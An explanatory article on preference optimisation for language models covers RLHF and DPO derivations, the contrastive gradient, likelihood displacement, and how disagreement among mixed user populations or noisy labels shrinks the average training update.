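# Contrastive learning signals in preference optimisation, and why mixed populations weaken them

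## How a language model learns from comparisons

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a language model learns from people's choices between alternative responses. Before this stage, the model usually learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate example answers.

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper, and both see the same two answers. One is two sentences long. The other fills a page, with a warning about hot water and advice for when the first attempt fails. The first person picks the short answer and the second picks the long one. Both choices enter one dataset, often with no record that they came from different people. How they affect the model depends on what the training method assumes about the people who chose.

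Each entry in such a dataset is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one the person preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The comparison does not record why the person preferred one response or how strongly they preferred it.

### Where the comparisons come from

Developers often pay contractors to make the choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt.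 Every pair of responses in a ranking gives one comparison, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36.

Two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time, even with shared written instructions and a chat room for questions. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the dataset rarely shows whether a second person would have made the same choice.

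In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To test whether comparisons also help learning, they trained one version of the system on the true total reward of each clip and another on comparisons alone. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much, but neither version was consistently ahead on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on what people can supply reliably than on any general advantage in learning. However, a comparison does not record how strong a preference is.

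### Reward and the Bradley-Terry model

A dataset covers only the responses that somebody compared, and a model must handle all the others too. Researchers therefore assume that a quantity called reward lies behind the choices. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how much a person values response y to prompt x. Nobody observes it directly. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects it to choices:

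P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward gap is 2.2 in favour of a, the probability that the person chooses a is 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)) ≈ 1/1.11, or about 0.9. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and −2.2 gives 0.1. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

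The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The formula also treats choice as partly random. Someone whose reward for a is 2.2 higher than for b will still pick b one time in ten, and under this model the only reason for that choice is chance.

### Two routes from comparisons to a model

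A language model is treated as a policy, π, which gives a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The model builds a response from tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training.

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two parts. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number. Training adjusts that number to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The developers then let the policy generate new responses, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy that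 maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for departing from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

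RLHF takes a lot of computation and is awkward to run, because it uses several models and generates new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same objective can be optimised without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, as one would train a classifier. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard RLHF algorithm at its best setting. Human judges comparing the two methods' summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most six billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods compare at the scale of today's largest systems.

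DPO is now routine. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of training after the text-prediction stage. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Deriving the DPO loss

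The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and takes three steps.

**The best policy in closed form.** For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π produces. Now define a new distribution:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then rescaled. This formula can't be used to compute π\* directly, because nobody can sum over every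 possible response to find Z(x).

**The reward as a log ratio of policies.** Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy can be read as the best policy for some reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log ratio can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. These constants don't affect Bradley-Terry probabilities, so writing the reward as a log ratio doesn't limit the preferences it can represent.

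**Substitution into Bradley-Terry.** Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π\*, what remains is the margin:

h(a, b) = β log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x))

The margin is β times the log of how much the policy, relative to the reference policy, has raised a over b. It stands where the reward gap stood, so the predicted probability that a person chooses a over b is σ(h(a, b)). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible then means minimising

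DPO loss = the average over all comparisons of −log σ(h(chosen, rejected))

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero, every predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the margin to 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted probability to only 0.53. A prediction of 0.9 needs a margin of 2.2, so the policy must raise the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of e^22, roughly 3.6 billion. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, this factor amounts to only about 25% more probability per token when spread over a response of a hundred tokens.

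With β at 1, a factor of nine would be enough. A smaller β therefore allows larger departures from the reference policy for the same reward gap. OpenAI's DPO service offers β as a setting. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports experiments using that service on GPT-4.1 mini, with β from 2 down to 0.05, and treats smaller values as stronger preference pressure. The gradient of this loss determines how a single comparison moves the two probabilities.

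### One reward function for everybody

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response, but not on who is choosing. An RLHF reward model gives a response the same score whoever reads it, and DPO computes its margin from one policy for everyone in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call this the preference homogeneity assumption in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

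Under that assumption, the two people with the coffee stain share one reward gap between the short answer and the long one. If their choices were the only evidence, the best estimate of that gap would be zero, which would mean each person was equally likely to pick either answer. But the first person might always pick the short answer, and the second might always pick the long one.

Shirali and colleagues describe such cases by sorting people into user types. People of the same type share one reward function, and Bradley-Terry holds within each type, using that type's rewards. A mixed population contains more than one user type, so the share of it that chooses a over b is the average of the types' separate probabilities, weighted by the size of each type. Pooled training means training one model on everyone's comparisons without identifying who made each one. Ordinary RLHF and DPO both use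 pooled training.

Agreement rates alone cannot show whether a population is mixed. Two different populations could produce the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors, assuming for simplicity that all pairs of responses were alike. If everybody shared one reward function and picked the better response 84% of the time, two people would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Two people drawn at random would agree just as often if 84% of people always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. The minority choices are errors in the first case, but in the second they reflect the settled view of 16% of people. Ouyang and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They wrote that where contractors disagree, a single model is unlikely to suit all of them, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority group.

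Developers can still have good reasons to want one model for everybody. They may have no way of knowing a user's type when the model is in use, and they may not want answers to questions of truth or safety to vary with the reader. Assuming a single reward function goes further than wanting a single model, because it is a claim about the data, and that claim is generally false in a mixed population. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

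A single reward function can always match a mixed population's choices between two responses, because some reward gap will produce the overall share, but it can fail with three. Suppose half of a population likes brevity, with a reward gap of 2.2 between a short answer and a medium one and the same gap between the medium one and a long one, while the other half does not care about length. Then 70% of choices favour short over medium (the average of 90% and 50%), and 70% favour medium over long. A single reward function that matches both figures needs a gap of about 0.85 at each step, or 1.7 from short to long, so it predicts that 85% will choose short over long. The true figure is 74%, because the half that likes brevity only rises from 90% to about 99%, and the other half stays at 50%.

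## What a chosen and a rejected response teach together

Gradient descent trains a model by changing its parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one comparison, the DPO loss gives the direction

β · σ(−h) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity rises as each parameter increases. Moving the parameters along ∇ log π(chosen | x) makes the chosen response more probable, and moving them against ∇ log π(rejected | x) makes the rejected one less probable. The update for a dataset averages this expression over its comparisons.

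The factor σ(−h) weights each comparison by the probability that the policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, currently gives to the opposite choice. Every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight rises to 0.9 if the margin falls to −2.2, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and drops to 0.1 if the margin reaches +2.2. Training therefore puts most weight on the comparisons that the policy still gets wrong.

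The difference in brackets is the contrastive signal, and it sets the direction of the update. A very small model is enough to show how it works.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model can give only three answers to the question about the coffee stain: the short answer, the long answer, and a suggestion to take the jumper to a dry cleaner. The model turns three scores, called logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. All three logits start at zero, so each answer starts with a probability of one third. One person chooses the short answer over the long one. Training changes the logits directly, with β at 0.1 and a step size of 1.

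The log-probability of an answer rises by 2/3 for each unit added to its own logit and falls by 1/3 for each unit added to another answer's logit. Subtracting the rejected answer's rates from the chosen answer's gives the combined signal from the pair.

| | Short (chosen) | Long (rejected) | Dry cleaner (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of log π(short) | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Gradient of log π(long) | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
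| Difference | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| DPO step (difference × 0.1 × 0.5) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning step | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

After the DPO step, the short answer has a probability of about 35.0%, the long answer 31.7% and the dry-cleaner answer 33.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the short answer alone moves them to about 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. The direction of these changes matters more than their size, which differs partly because β scales the DPO step, and developers set the step size separately for each method anyway. DPO lowers only the probability of the rejected long answer, while supervised fine-tuning lowers the probabilities of the long and dry-cleaner answers equally, although nobody judged the dry-cleaner answer.

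The same subtraction applies token by token inside longer responses. If both answers begin "Rinse the stain with cold water", the gradients for those tokens are the same and cancel. After the answers diverge, the cancellation is only approximate, but whatever they have in common still contributes little. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns the smallest number, it differs from the correct one in the choice between largest and smallest, so the model learns that choice. If the rejected program returns the largest number but never anything below zero, it already contains the right idea, and the model learns only that the lower limit is wrong.

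Supervised fine-tuning has no such subtraction, so the model moves towards everything in the chosen response, including its faults. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO instead, with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected, raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The model could learn from the three-versus-two pairs that more headings are better, but not how many are enough.

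### Training with and without the downward push

In 2024 practitioners disagreed about whether they needed reinforcement learning or DPO, or whether supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses was enough. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared the methods on simple decision problems, synthetic language tasks and two public preference datasets. They sorted the methods by whether each one explicitly lowers the probability of some responses, which they called a negative gradient, and whether it trains on fresh responses from the current policy (on-policy sampling). Standard RLHF has both properties, while DPO has only the negative gradient.

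Methods that used a negative gradient or on-policy sampling generally did better than supervised methods that used neither. The advantage was largest when the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. When it already produced good responses often, supervised fine-tuning could work well on its own. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the advantage to speed. Supervised training pushes up the probability of all the good responses at once and moves probability away from bad ones slowly, while the other methods can quickly concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses.

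The study assumes that all the preferences come from one true reward function. If so, concentrating quickly on a few high-reward responses is an advantage. In a mixed population, it could also mean concentrating on the responses that one user type likes.

### Responses that nobody compared

The dry-cleaner answer's logit stayed the same because the answer was not part of the comparison. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. If a response never appears in the dataset, a gradient descent step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged, however good the response is.

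The proof relies on two simplifications. It treats the log ratio of each response, log(π/π_ref), as a quantity that training can change independently of the others, and it drops terms of the order of the step size squared. Even the three-answer model departs slightly from the result. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of the dry-cleaner answer falls from 33.33% to 33.31%, and it would change more if the short and long answers had started with unequal probabilities.

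A real language model departs from the theorem much more, because the same parameters produce every response. A change that makes one short answer more probable tends to make other short answers more probable too, including on other prompts. None of the DPO responses in the headings experiment contained more than three headings, yet the trained model averaged 81. The theorem describes the direct effect of the loss and can't be used to predict how the model will generalise. It still supports Pan and colleagues' practical advice to include good responses in the comparisons, since an absent response can become more probable only through its resemblance to others.

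For a response that appears in the dataset, the training update depends on how often people prefer it to its rivals there and how often the current policy predicts they will. If people prefer a response 70% of the time and the policy predicts 50%, the response's probability rises. It stops rising when the prediction reaches 70%, and falls if the prediction goes higher. A response can therefore win most of its comparisons and still lose probability during training.

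### The ratio of chosen to rejected

Pan and colleagues also derive where DPO ends up if training succeeds completely. Let π_w(y | x) be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt, and π_l(y | x) the distribution of rejected ones. The policy that minimises the loss is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected gain probability, and responses equally common in both gain nothing except through rescaling. DPO behaves as if the reward of a response were log(π_w/π_l). That reward describes the dataset as a whole, so it combines the choices of everybody in it.

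The formula requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent draws for each prompt, though it doesn't require people to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary comparisons break the independence condition. Suppose every comparison is between the same short and long answers, and the short one wins 60% of the time. The two responses are completely dependent, because whenever one is chosen, the other is rejected. With β at 1 and equal reference probabilities, minimising the DPO loss directly makes the short answer 1.5 times as probable as the long one (0.6/0.4). The formula multiplies the short answer's probability by 1.5 and the long one's by 1/1.5, so it correctly favours the short answer but exaggerates the difference, making it 2.25 times as probable.

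Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Their clearest case sets β to 1 and draws the rejected responses from the reference policy. The reference policy then cancels, and the best policy is exactly π_w, so the model learns to imitate the chosen responses. Their experiments, however, used a β of 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference policy, its probability is then multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling, instead of by 2. At that setting the best policy goes well past the chosen responses, as the number of headings did.

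When the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones, the downward push on the rejected responses averages out to roughly zero. In the three-answer model, each answer is equally likely to be the rejected one, and the three gradients (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) sum to zero. Training is then close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a pull back towards the reference policy. This approximation requires a small β, which keeps the weights near 0.5.

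Pan and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They scored both versions on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model and the score is adjusted for length. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and supervised fine-tuning 18.7%. On the larger UltraFeedback dataset, they reached 37.6% and 35.8%, up from 12.7% before training. Most of the improvement came from the chosen responses, but in this set-up the model had little left to learn from making the rejected responses less likely.

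### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Pan and colleagues tested developers' common assumption that a comparison is more useful when the two responses differ widely in quality. They used five responses to each prompt, ranked by a reward model. On UltraFeedback, when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the AlpacaEval score ranged only from 33.6% to 36.5%. The score rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one from low to best.

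The second comparison does not isolate quality, because a better chosen response also widens the gap. A further set of datasets separated the two. Better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while wider gaps added 1.4 and 0.8 when the chosen responses were identical. The changes in the data differed in size, but each point of reward-model score added to the chosen responses still raised AlpacaEval results by about 2 to 4 points, while each point of extra gap raised them by less than one. Pan and colleagues conclude that contrast helps mainly because the methods people use to widen the gap also select better chosen responses.

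Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model, the supervised version of Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had built its comparisons from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to pick the better responses. Geng and colleagues took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model they trained matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. They found that the chosen response only had to be about as good as what the starting model could write. Above that threshold, the size of the gap in quality between the two responses mattered most.

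They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller model in the same family, so the chosen responses could not be better than what it already produced. Its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while supervised fine-tuning on the same answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain depended on which response was marked as chosen.

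Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Pan and colleagues drew their main conclusion from AlpacaEval, which scores answers by a judge model's preferences, and the style of the chosen responses can affect that score directly. Geng and colleagues averaged over tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. On the mathematics benchmark in Pan and colleagues' experiment, better chosen responses added only 0.7 and 2.8 points. But a wider gap added nothing there, so the choice of benchmark cannot explain the whole disagreement.

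More recent work suggests that the quality gap is a poor measure of contrast. Cai and colleagues kept the prompts and chosen programs fixed and changed only the source of the rejected programs, all of which failed at least one test. When the rejected programs came from an untrained copy of the 14-billion-parameter model they were training, the trained model's programs passed their tests 59.73% of the time. When the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter model instead, the pass rate rose to 63.28%. This result is evidence against the view that rejected responses matter little.

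Cai and colleagues also tried gibberish as the rejected response, which makes the quality gap about as wide as it can be. At three of the four model sizes, this added almost nothing to continued supervised fine-tuning on the chosen programs, likely because a model can make gibberish less probable without learning anything about programming. Real programs with their tokens shuffled worked better than gibberish at every size, by up to 0.73 points. When they picked rejected programs from a fixed set of candidates, those less probable under the reference policy worked better. They attribute this to very probable wrong answers often being near misses that share most of their features with the right one.

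Improving the chosen responses is probably the safer option for a developer who can obtain better ones. But a comparison can also teach a model something that neither response does well, provided the two differ in the relevant respect. For example, a comparison between a short and a long answer can teach a preference for brevity even if both answers are mediocre. This matters for learning people's preferences, where there may be no response that everyone would call better.

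### When the chosen response loses probability

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log ratios, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records an extreme case, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, was trained on the same 100 comparisons for 1,000 passes. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6.

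The lost probability must go to other responses, which is harmless if those are just as good. To see where the probability went, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but it moved to variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

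An invented example with one internal feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the model computes a number s, and the logit of each word is s times a fixed coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training must lower s. Lowering it by 1 reduces the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 1.5, so the margin improves, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 1. Subtracting the coefficient of "Never" from that of "No" removes most of the negative meaning the two words share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. In a real model each word has a long list of coefficients. Razin and colleagues show that the chosen response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses in similar ways.

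The effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the comparisons whose two responses were most similar prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss.

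Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with ordinary DPO. The margin, measured without the factor β, rose by 14.45, but the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less probable, and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the damage to rejected responses that are already very improbable. Pushing these down further teaches the model little, but the probability it frees tends to go to whichever outputs the model already gives the highest probability. Their method weakens the downward push as a rejected response becomes improbable. With it, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose by between 1.17 and 1.30, and that of unrelated responses fell by less than 4. The margin grew by only 8.5 to 8.9, so a large margin is not good evidence that training has gone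 well.

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a different imbalance. The DPO gradient is equal in size for the two log-probabilities, but not for the probabilities themselves. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient with respect to probability is five times larger for the rejected response. The method compensates by giving the chosen response a larger coefficient as the policy comes to favour it.

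Whether the imbalance is a defect depends partly on whether change is measured in absolute or relative terms. Training changes parameters, and raising both probabilities by a tenth of their value adds 0.01 to a probability of 0.10 but only 0.002 to a probability of 0.02. The evidence for the correction is modest. The best AlpacaEval score rose from 46.4% to 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 on each figure, and the corrected method beat DPO in 13 of 16 settings. The methods were about equal on two other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues distinguish this imbalance from likelihood displacement and leave open whether their correction reduces displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* is one of several attempts to explain displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theory as partial.

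### Three causes of a weak update

A dataset can produce a small average update because the responses in each pair are nearly identical. The two gradients then almost cancel, so little remains to be multiplied by a weight of 0.5. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs with small margins as noisy and unsuitable for direct training with a loss like DPO's, although they may still hold useful information. Developers can avoid this by comparing responses that differ more clearly in the respect they care about.

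The update is also small when the policy has already fitted the comparisons. Even if the two responses differ greatly, the weight σ(−h) has shrunk, to about 0.01 at a margin of 4.6. This is why easy pairs stopped contributing in the GPT-2 experiment. Such a weak update usually means that the policy already predicts the recorded choices, but it doesn't show that the chosen responses have become more probable.

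Disagreement between people weakens the update even when neither of these conditions holds. If a second person chooses the long answer to the coffee question, that comparison contributes −0.05 to the short answer's logit and +0.05 to the long one's, cancelling the first person's contribution. Each comparison still has a clear contrast and a full weight of 0.5, so measuring the size of the individual gradients before averaging distinguishes disagreement from the other two causes. Collecting more comparisons from the same two people would not strengthen the average update.

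## How disagreement among users shrinks the average update

Two opposite choices about the coffee stain cancel exactly at the start of training. Most populations split less evenly, and the margin moves away from zero during training. The effect on a pair of responses, a and b, then depends on a single number, p, the share of comparisons between them in which people chose a.

### The average push on a margin

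Let h be the policy's margin for a over b. Each comparison in which someone chose a moves the parameters by β · σ(−h) in the direction that raises a relative to b. Each comparison in which someone chose b moves them by β · σ(h) in exactly the opposite direction. The average over all the comparisons of this pair is

β · [p · σ(−h) − (1 − p) · σ(h)] · [∇ log π(a | x) − ∇ log π(b | x)]

Since σ(−h) equals 1 − σ(h), the first bracket simplifies to

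average push = p − σ(h)

The average push is the share of choices that went to a, minus the share that the policy predicts. At the start of training h is zero, so the push is p − 1/2. This is half the net preference for a, meaning the share of comparisons that a wins minus the share it loses. The push shrinks as the margin grows, and it reaches zero when σ(h) equals p, at

h = ln(p / (1 − p))

If everyone always chooses a over b, p is 1 and the average update never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing as long as training continues. The same result holds for a reward model, with the reward gap r(a) − r(b) in place of h and without the factor β.

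Now suppose the population contains two user types with opposite tastes. A share q of people prefer a, the rest prefer b, and everyone picks their own favourite with probability s. Then p = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s), and rearranging gives

p − 1/2 = (2q − 1) · (s − 1/2)

The term s − 1/2 is the initial update that people who prefer a would produce on their own. Mixing the two types of people multiplies it by 2q − 1, the difference between their shares of the population. With an 80% majority, the initial update is therefore 60% as large as it would be if everyone agreed, and with a 55% majority it is only 10% as large.

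### A population split 70/30

Suppose 70% of people prefer the short answer to the coffee question and 30% prefer the long one, and each person chooses their favourite 90% of the time. The short answer then wins 66% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The starting push is 0.16, compared with 0.40 if everyone preferred the short answer. The final margin falls by a larger proportion, from 2.20 to 0.66.

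In the three-answer model, the first averaged step raises the short answer's logit by 0.016, compared with 0.04 without the minority. After 100 such steps, the margin is about 0.25 instead of 0.63. Developers usually stop training long before every margin has settled, so smaller updates matter even when the final margin would have been large enough.

The people who prefer the long answer fare worse. Alone, they would produce a starting push of −0.40, but pooled training moves the margin in the other direction. By the end, the policy predicts that a person will choose the short answer 66% of the time, although these people choose it only 10% of the time. Their comparisons then produce an average push of −0.56 each, while the majority's produce an average of 0.24. Training stops there because the majority is larger, so the two groups' total pushes cancel (0.7 × 0.24 = 0.3 × 0.56).

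When users are split 50/50 between two answers, the average update is zero from the start of training. The policy then keeps whatever preference the reference policy had between them, no matter how strongly users feel.

The factor 2q − 1 applies only when both types of user have equally strong preferences. If 60% of people prefer the short answer by a reward gap of 0.5 and 40% prefer the long one by a gap of 4, the short answer wins only 38% of comparisons, so the average update favours the long answer even though most people prefer the short one.

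### The cost in comparisons

Disagreement shrinks the average without shrinking the individual updates. The push from a single comparison has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) at any margin, so the average over n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep this error at a fixed fraction of the starting push, n must grow in proportion to

p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)²

This comes to 0.56 when everyone prefers the short answer and 8.8 when the population splits 70/30. The mixed population therefore needs about 16 times as many comparisons for the same relative precision. The table gives the figures for other splits, again assuming that each person chooses their favourite 90% of the time.

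| Split | Share choosing short (p) | Starting push | Final margin | Comparisons for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 56 |
| 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 144 |
| 70/30 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 877 |
| 60/40 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 3,806 |
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The problem is clearest in small batches. If training uses batches of nine comparisons of this pair, most comparisons will favour the long answer in about 16% of batches from the 70/30 population, compared with less than 0.1% if everyone preferred the short answer.

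Research on labelling errors uses the same mathematics. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies datasets in which a random share ε of the recorded choices are reversed. If everyone preferred the short answer but 30% of their choices were randomly reversed, the short answer would also win 66% of comparisons. The paper estimates that a DPO variant corrected for these errors needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO on clean data, or 6.25 times as many at 30%. The rest of the factor of 16 comes from the choices being less predictable, as p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

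Another test used film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, learned from 10,000 comparisons to continue reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the choices and the final scores. On clean data, DPO reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 40% of the choices reversed, which cuts the average initial update to a fifth of its original size, the average score was 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.32. The average also fluctuated during training, dropping from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400. Each batch held 16 comparisons, of which an average of 9.6 were not reversed. That is only 1.6 more than half, while the standard deviation between batches was about 2. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same reversed choices did worse, scoring 0.78, down from 0.99 on clean data.

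Their corrected version of DPO, which rescales the loss so that the average push matches that of the clean choices, went back up to 0.99 on the reversed data. In the 70/30 population, the same correction with ε at 0.3 would restore the majority's full push of 0.40 and remove the minority's influence entirely, which is right only if the minority's choices are mistakes.

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put incorrect or ambiguous choices at 20% to 40% of preference datasets. If all of these were reversed choices, the average update at the start of training would shrink to between 60% and 20% of its full size. The loss in practice also depends on how long training runs. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps. They find that performance on new comparisons falls as the noise rate rises, by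 an amount that depends on the number of comparisons and how the preferences are distributed.

### Differences in strength

Users can also weaken the average update when they all prefer the same response but by different amounts. Suppose half of a population prefers the short answer by a reward gap of 0.5 and the other half by a gap of 4. The two halves choose it about 62% and 98% of the time, which averages to 80%, so the final margin is about 1.4, less than the average reward gap of 2.25.

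The shortfall arises because the logistic function flattens as probabilities approach 100%. Someone who already chooses the short answer 98% of the time has only two percentage points left to gain, however much more they come to like it. If the stronger gap rose from 4 to 40, the average gap would rise to 20.25, but the margin would rise only from 1.40 to 1.46. Shirali and colleagues point out that DPO targets the average reward of a mixed population only if the average choice probability is close to the probability implied by the average reward gap. This approximation is good when everyone's reward gaps are small or similar, but poor when a few people have much stronger preferences than the rest.

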